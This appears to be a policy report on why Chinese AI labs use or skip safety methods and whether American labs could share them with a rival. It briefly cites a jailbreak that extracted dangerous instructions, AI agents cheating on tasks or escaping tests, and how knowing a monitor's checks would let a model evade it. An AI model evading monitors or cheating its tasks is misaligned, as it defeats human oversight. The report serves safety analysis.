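This explains why DeepSeek or Moonshot might see little point in building a classifier for people who download their models, but not why they would do without one on their own websites and APIs, where users cannot remove it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a useful test because its weights are private. In late 2025, according to Lingua Sinica, staff at the China Media Project got dangerous instructions from it with a jailbreak used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since fixed the weakness, and it closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt.

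Alibaba had already published Qwen3Guard by then. Either the company wasn't using the classifier to protect Qwen3-Max in this way, or it was, and the classifier missed an old trick. Either case suggests that a lab can have a method without using it well, though a few informal tests can't show how often Qwen3-Max failed.

Developers of open-weight models also have some influence over large companies that run them. Just Security reports that Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to require a classifier. The responsibility now often falls on the customer. Microsoft, for example, states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

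### The cost of computing power

Chinese labs have less access to advanced chips than their American competitors because the US restricts exports, so they have more reason to avoid safeguards that use a lot of computing power. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, increased the computing power needed to run Claude by almost a quarter.

Cheaper options exist now. The computing power that a model needs for each token depends roughly on how many parameters it uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion, so having the smallest Qwen3Guard check every token would add approximately:

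0.6 / 22 ≈ 2.7 per cent

The largest version would add about 36 per cent. The smallest scored 88.1 when it checked whole English messages, only 1.9 points below the largest. A lab that wanted a basic safeguard on its chatbot could probably run one, and Anthropic's newest design needs even less computing power.

A shortage of chips is a better explanation for weak internal monitoring. A Chinese lab with few to spare would have to train its next model more slowly to match the 20 per cent or so that OpenAI devotes to monitoring.

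### What the rules ask for

The binding rules on Chinese labs mostly concern the content AI products show the public. According to QOSHE's article, Beijing has historically prioritised "content security", or keeping models from producing politically sensitive or ideologically unwelcome material. Companies have focused on this too.

Tests suggest that Chinese labs are good at controlling what their models talk about when they try. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot evidently applies the most control where regulators are likely to look. Alibaba also put work into political content, testing Qwen3Guard on 1,412 messages and 4,038 answers. Both companies could have put similar effort into restricting help with weapons.

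The rules on dangerous capabilities are looser. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China doesn't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. In September 2025, Chinese authorities updated a safety framework to cover AI that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control. The framework guides companies, but it puts much less pressure on them than the risk of losing permission to operate.

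If rules are the main obstacle, new rules should change what labs do. The draft export ban is some evidence that rules can do this, since around the same time Moonshot and Tencent released models that were weaker at hacking. More evidence may follow, because China's top economic planning agency said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

### Judgements about risk

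Chinese labs may also think their models are not dangerous enough to need expensive safeguards. Until recently they could reasonably point out that American models were more capable. An attacker would gain little from a Chinese model if a stronger American one gave the same help.

That argument has weakened. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Anthropic had put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 seven months before GPT-5.2 was released. If overall ability is a fair guide to knowledge of weapons, Chinese models have passed the level at which Anthropic decided it needed classifiers. The classifiers now on American models also give attackers more reason to choose a Chinese model, even a less capable one.

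Anthropic added those safeguards as a precaution, without showing that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them. A less cautious company could make a different decision from the same test results. Chinese researchers told American visitors in spring 2026 that safety was mostly the government's job, a view that would make a lab slower to act before it had to.

Competition encourages Chinese labs to interpret safety requirements loosely. Lingua Sinica reports that the Chinese government wants AI to reach 70 per cent of the country's society and economy within two years, and argues that such targets often override safety in practice. American labs also compete hard, so competition alone does not explain the difference. But a Chinese lab that refuses more requests than its competitors risks losing customers, and until recently the Chinese government had done little to reward caution about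 weapons or hacking.

### Missing know-how

American secrecy would matter most if Chinese labs were held back by missing know-how. QOSHE's article claims that China lacks the technical infrastructure the United States has for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. American labs can draw on independent testers, specialist safety companies and a government institute with access to models before release.

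Alibaba, at least, does not lack ordinary classifier engineering skills. Its Qwen team can generate training data, detect harm token by token and use a classifier to train a model. Other labs can download the result and study the report. Labs also don't need unpublished knowledge to test their models against jailbreaks that are already circulating.

The shortage is more likely to be of people who can write classifier rules for biological weapons, spend months attacking a safeguard or respond well to a monitor's alerts. China has biologists and hackers, but a lab has to hire them, give them access and act on what they find. More publication would speed up this work, but managers would still have to pay for it.

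### Sorting the cases

Different explanations apply to different methods, so it helps to compare what American labs have published about each method with what Chinese labs are known to do.

| Method | What American labs have published | What Chinese labs are known to have done | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety classifiers | Papers and downloadable models | Alibaba built and released Qwen3Guard | Published and adopted |
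| Classifiers for weapons of mass destruction | A detailed design, with rules for chemical weapons only | No publicly known equivalent | Published and apparently not adopted |
| Keeping training pressure off the chain of thought | The rule and the reasons for it | Alibaba penalised unsafe reasoning in an experiment | Published and not adopted, at least there |
| Weakening a model's hacking skills | Mainly the principle | Moonshot and Tencent did it | Unpublished but reinvented |
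| Detecting escape attempts during reinforcement learning without teaching the model to evade the detector | That Anthropic does it | No publicly known equivalent | Unpublished and apparently absent |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard shows that a Chinese lab will adopt a published method when it has a use for it. Alibaba needs to moderate content, and it can offer the classifier to the companies that buy its AI services. This strengthens the case against secrecy, because Chinese labs might also adopt some of the methods that American labs have withheld. But Alibaba is only one company, and Chinese law already gives it a reason to want general moderation.

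When a lab doesn't use a published method, secrecy is usually not the obstacle, and more papers on the same subject would probably achieve little. The rule about chains of thought is a good example because it can be stated in one sentence and costs nothing to copy. Classifiers against weapons of mass destruction are a less certain case. A lab might have read Anthropic's papers, estimated the cost of replacing the biological rules and red-team data that the company withheld, and given up. Secrecy would then be partly responsible, even though most of the method is public.

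Secrecy seems to delay other labs and make more work for them without keeping the method from them. Moonshot and Tencent apparently worked out for themselves how to weaken a model's hacking skills, although researchers outside the frontier labs had also published work on filtering training data. Nobody has shown publicly how well the two labs' methods work or how much useful programming skill the models lost. An independent test of K3.1 Pro on the tasks K3 attempted would help answer this. If K3.1 Pro still attacks the simulated network almost as well as K3 did, Moonshot has reproduced the idea without weakening the model's hacking skills much.

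Secrecy could do the most harm where American labs have published very little and Chinese labs have nothing similar. Anthropic's detector for reinforcement learning may be such a case. To build one, a Chinese lab would have to discover for itself how to keep the model from learning to evade it. But a lab might also lack the chips, the staff or any interest in the problem, in which case it would have no detector even if Anthropic published everything.

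Outsiders can hardly ever confirm that a case belongs in this group. Chinese labs disclose little about internal safety work, so silence is weak evidence that they lack a method. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab has an internal monitor, and that a lab with one would announce it 20 per cent of the time. If the lab announces nothing, the chance that it has a monitor falls only to:

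(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent

The figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any lab that rarely discusses its safeguards. Testing the finished model doesn't help much either, because internal monitoring leaves few traces in it.

American labs' practices are just as hard to see. Outsiders know about Anthropic's detector because the company mentioned it in a post after its own models had broken into real systems. If an American lab has a useful safeguard that it has never mentioned, nobody outside can check whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has one too. The known cases therefore mostly involve methods that American labs have at least partly disclosed, and they probably understate how much secrecy matters. Evaluators with access to labs in both countries could correct this, but the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI have made so far cover only their own companies.

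## Could safety methods be shared with a rival without strengthening it?

American labs could give Chinese labs any unpublished know-how that would help make their models safer. But the US government treats China as a rival, and a method that makes a Chinese model safer might also make it more useful to the Chinese army. American officials faced a similar choice during the Cold War, when they wanted the Soviet Union to keep firm control of its nuclear weapons but did not want to help it build better ones.

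### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It guards against thieves and rogue officers but doesn't make the weapon more powerful. The first PALs were fairly simple, so an American could explain one without giving away much about the bomb. Engineers later built the locks deep into the weapons and made them disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses, so explaining a later PAL might reveal how the bomb worked.

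*Keep your enemies safer*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries but refused to share it with others. The refusals seem puzzling because an accidental nuclear explosion would threaten people far beyond the country that owned the weapon.

| Country | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
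| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Simple | Shared |
| Russia | From the mid-1990s | Complex | Shared |
| China | 1990s | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | From 1998 | Complex | Withheld |

Other scholars had explained these decisions by their political drawbacks and the danger of helping another country's weapons programme. Ding argues that the technology's complexity also matters. American officials could explain a simple lock in a conversation or a speech. A complex system also requires tacit knowledge, which scientists pass on by working together, as the laser builders did. To do this without revealing weapons secrets, they have to trust each other. An expert who suspects a visitor's motives will probably say too little to help.

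In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and built this kind of trust. American contacts with Chinese weapons scientists were more limited and broke down late in the decade after the United States accused China of nuclear spying. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, likewise concludes that a lack of earlier contact made it harder to help China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured it.

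Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was a much weaker rival than the Soviet Union, and American officials feared it would lose control of its weapons. RAND also gives a reason for refusing Pakistan that is unrelated to tacit knowledge. American policymakers worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger. Still, Ding identifies a practical obstacle that would remain even if the politics improved.

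Contacts between experts also have to be maintained. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that competition between the two countries has since "derailed official engagement". Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, so a few people would know whom to contact if the governments wanted to resume official talks on nuclear security.

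### Which AI safeguards resemble a simple lock?

A classifier safeguard is much like an early PAL in that an engineer can explain its design on paper. Astroware built HaloGuard from Anthropic's published description, with no publicly known help from the company. Anyone can also download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard without contacting OpenAI's engineers.

Internal monitoring is more like a later PAL, because an adviser can't help much without seeing the lab's own tools, permissions and training runs. An American engineer who set up a monitor at DeepSeek would learn a lot about how DeepSeek trains its agents. If the engineer explained how OpenAI's monitor worked in practice, DeepSeek would learn about OpenAI's training too. Judging alerts also takes practice. If Ding is right, labs in the two countries would need long, regular contact before they could share much of this knowledge, and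 so far they have had only occasional visits and meetings.

The nuclear comparison has important limits. A PAL adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, whereas some safety training also improves a model's performance. The US government owned its nuclear technology and could decide by itself to share it, but Anthropic and OpenAI own most of the relevant AI methods and have commercial reasons not to share them. The Soviet Union kept its weapons, while DeepSeek and Moonshot give their models away, so a safeguard that a Chinese lab accepts may be missing from the copies other people run.

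### Four risks of working together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance.
- It could help the rival catch up, either through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share.
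- It could expose other national secrets. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's power grid could require details of the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The 22 researchers used these risks to compare four areas of work. They judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not recommend avoiding the other two.

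Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. This is fairly safe because inspectors mostly confirm what the other side has already told them. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors could still learn too much, for instance how a data centre protects its hardware. A dishonest partner might also build a flaw into the verification tools that let it pass inspections while breaking the rules. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

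Good verification would also help outsiders, who currently can't tell whether a Chinese lab uses a safeguard it has never mentioned. In principle, a lab could prove that it runs a certain classifier without handing over the classifier or the model. But the methods are at an early stage. For example, mathematical proofs about software do not yet work for large language models or complex agents.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a company safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to promote rules that suit their own industries.

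Infrastructure covers shared tools and computers. Sharing a testing tool such as Inspect probably reveals nothing sensitive, but a partner could use a shared computing cluster to build something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues also count systems for monitoring and controlling AI as infrastructure. They think rivals could compare how well such systems work without the same risks as testing models together.

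Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Testers often need special techniques to get a model's best performance, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built this instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to create that ability, because the score would show their progress.

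These ratings are expert judgements. The team did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation, so a riskier area might be worth the effort when a low-risk one is not. The areas are also broad. "Evaluations", for example, includes both a test for biased answers, which two rivals could easily write together, and a test of whether a model can design a pathogen.

### Sharing a classifier, a monitor or a biology test

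The framework is more useful for specific things a lab might share. The ratings below are only a rough application of Bucknall and colleagues' approach to four items they did not rate themselves.

| What the lab shares | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier design | Low | Low | Low | Low |
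| Red-team data for the classifier | Low | Low | High | High |
| Monitoring procedure | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Biological-risk test | Low | Medium | High | High |

A **classifier design** is the safest of these to share. It doesn't improve the main model, and Anthropic has already published most of its own. A Chinese company might release a more powerful model because it had a good classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the classifier would block some of the most dangerous uses.

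The same design can also block political speech, a side effect that the four risks leave out. RAND points out that training on human ratings can teach a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as to value freedom. A better classifier could likewise help Chinese companies censor. The extra harm would probably be small, since Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is already good at detecting politically sensitive messages.

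**Red-team data** is much more dangerous to share. Anthropic's collection of about 7,000 exchanges presumably includes some attacks that worked and some of the answers they produced. Someone who obtained it could try the attacks on Claude or other companies' models. Anthropic could remove the answers and share only old attacks that it has since blocked, but a classifier that stops old attacks may miss new ones.

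A trusted tester could get around this. The Chinese lab would send its classifier to the tester, who would run Anthropic's attacks against it and report only the share that got through. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of testing environments that keep the test data private. The lab would get a fair comparison with Anthropic's classifier but would not see which attacks its own classifier had missed. Finding a tester that both countries trusted with the material could be harder than building the software.

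The risk of sharing a **monitoring procedure** depends on how much detail is shared. Another lab can adopt OpenAI's published rule for pausing a run without learning anything about OpenAI's systems. A full list of what the monitor checks, and how often, would reveal what it misses. A thief who had broken into OpenAI could use that list to avoid detection, and so could a model trained on it.

Better monitoring might also help a rival compete. A lab that catches its agents cheating on practice tasks can train agents that do the work properly, and customers will pay more for them. Ready-made monitoring software could also pose a risk to the recipient. A monitor reads everything the agents do, so DeepSeek would be foolish to install one from an American company without inspecting all of its code.

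Labs could pass on some of the tacit knowledge without opening their real systems to each other. Engineers from both countries could practise on simulated logs, decide separately whether to stop each run, and compare their reasons. A newcomer would learn which alarms experienced engineers ignore and which worry them. The exercise would teach less than a year of answering real alerts, but it wouldn't reveal either lab's training methods.

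Some parts of a **biological-risk test** are much riskier to share than others. Another lab could safely design its own test from what OpenAI has published about its virology test. The attack scenarios that OpenAI shows only to selected experts would be the riskiest to share. Techniques for getting a model's best performance fall in between. Testers need them to avoid underestimating the danger, but they might also help the developer make the model more capable.

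Chinese researchers have already tested models for biological risks, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did in 2025, so they don't need a complete test from the United States. They could learn a lot from comparing notes on which abilities to measure and what score should cause concern. What a Chinese lab would find hardest to replace, such as fresh red-team data and detailed knowledge of biological weapons, is also the riskiest to share.

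### RAND's case for sticking to procedures

RAND advises the United States to talk to China about AI safety but thinks it would be safer to avoid technical matters. It recommends topics such as risk-management procedures, incident reporting, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and lessons from running a government safety institute.

RAND's main concern is that safety research often improves capabilities too. Developers can use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better. Research on how models work inside, done partly to check whether they are safe, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese labs, which are short of chips.

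The commentary also compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which might encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". An army might avoid an AI system that often makes mistakes but start to rely on one that makes fewer. If the improved system were still unreliable, using it could cause a crisis that would not have happened without the improvement. American officials had the same worry about Pakistan's weapons.

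RAND partly accepts the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress at leading labs speeds up. This reply is convincing for a training technique that makes models more capable, but much less so for a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. If China gets such a filter six months later, the United States gains little, and everyone spends six more months exposed to misuse of Chinese models.

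RAND's January 2025 advice to concentrate on procedures fits what has since been learned about Chinese labs. Moonshot was slow to respond when Mindgard warned it about jailbreaks, and a better procedure for handling warnings would have helped more than a better classifier. Talks about procedures could also benefit the United States. When RAND wrote its commentary, China's three sets of rules on AI systems all required some kind of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that American officials lacked.

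### Carnegie's case for sharing test methods

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, goes further in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. They would share some information but would not need a binding treaty.

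He thinks one of the most valuable things to share would be ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately escaping human control. He recognises that explaining how to test for an ability can come close to explaining how to create it, so he suggests discussing testing in more general terms if the details seem too risky. He also expects both sides to benefit, since Chinese researchers might make the next breakthrough in safety.

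Sheehan says that if a method would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. RAND's seatbelt argument shows what could go wrong. Suppose that the total risk from a model is:

risk = rate of dangerous failures × capability × amount of use

If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer dangerous failures, and nobody uses the model any more than before, the new risk as a share of the old one is:

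0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765

The risk therefore falls by 23.5 per cent. It would return to its old level only if use increased by a factor of:

1 / 0.765 ≈ 1.31

Sharing the method would increase the total risk only if people responded by using the model over 31 per cent more, in equally dangerous ways. The formula is very simple and ignores any advantage China gains over the United States, but it helps show where Sheehan and RAND are each likely to be right. A filter against biological weapons gives people little reason to use a chatbot more, but a method that makes military planning software more dependable could easily lead an army to use that software several times as much.

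Sheehan also values the talks themselves. If neither government knows what the other is doing about safety, each will tend to assume the other is being reckless, and may then take more risks itself. American officials can't just take a Chinese official's word that he tests for a certain danger, but Sheehan thinks they can usually tell in a serious conversation whether the other side has thought hard about it. This is plausible, though such conversations are better for judging someone's understanding than for finding out what DeepSeek does.

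His one firm condition is that the United States should not offer to relax its chip export limits in return for Chinese promises on safety. He thinks a government that treated safety as a concession would make only a half-hearted effort.

### The security case against sharing

Some American officials put more trust in staying ahead than in helping China with safety. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy also depends on keeping a long lead.

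A lead in AI helps American companies defend themselves, because they can use stronger models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. But it doesn't stop a hacker from downloading a Chinese model and using it to attack them. Classifiers wouldn't stop this either. Removing the model's hacking skills before release might, so refusing to share a method for doing this could leave American companies more exposed.

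A more serious problem for those who favour sharing is that the United States could not easily check whether a Chinese lab used a monitoring method to catch dangerous agents or only to build better agents for the army. This is a good reason not to share methods that work equally well for both purposes. It doesn't apply to methods with only one plausible use, or to anything already in a published paper.

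### Chinese views

Chinese leaders support cooperation on AI safety in general terms. In September 2026, the Chinese government said that China and the United States could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and foreign policy. After the leaders' next meeting, in November, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping had told Donald Trump that their countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In neither statement did China ask for or offer a particular safety method.

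Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese and Western academics at a meeting in Venice identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. China has also been the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. RAND adds that important staff at several Chinese institutions have expressed concern about global risks and support for international cooperation.

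*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in China's official newspaper China Daily, also covered a discussion of practical approaches at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It's hard to say how much these experts influence Chinese labs. The Chinese government might also limit what the labs can share, since its draft export ban could cover some of the country's best models.

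### From Washington to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a new dialogue on AI.

In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. According to the Associated Press, Xinhua's account of the same talks mentioned AI but gave no specifics (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

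Trump and Xi then agreed to create a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue".

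The agreement had no means of enforcement or verification. The article in War on the Rocks therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. But a country can easily abandon such arrangements. In 2023 Russia stopped giving other European countries information about its armed forces that it had agreed to share.

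On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan proposed something similar in July. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks, but that a grand bargain on AI was very unlikely (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). If Chan is right about Trump's reasons, the talks could become harder to sustain as Chinese labs catch up, even though better safeguards in China would then matter more.

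Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks describes the military agreement at some length but does not mention exchanging testing methods.

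In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

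Even if both governments want to exchange testing practices, they don't have all the knowledge themselves. CAISI could compare methods with CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory without involving any company, since all three have tested models. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have to share what they have learned about monitoring their own agents, or allow officials to pass it on.

The incident channel could help without anyone sharing a method. A warning might lead DeepSeek or Moonshot to check their logs, as OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its own. For this to work, the governments would have to pass warnings on to the labs, and they have not publicly said whether they will. They would also have to count an agent's escape from a test as an incident, even if it harmed nobody in the other country. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the channel's effect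 would depend on how the agreement defined an incident and who would answer at each end.
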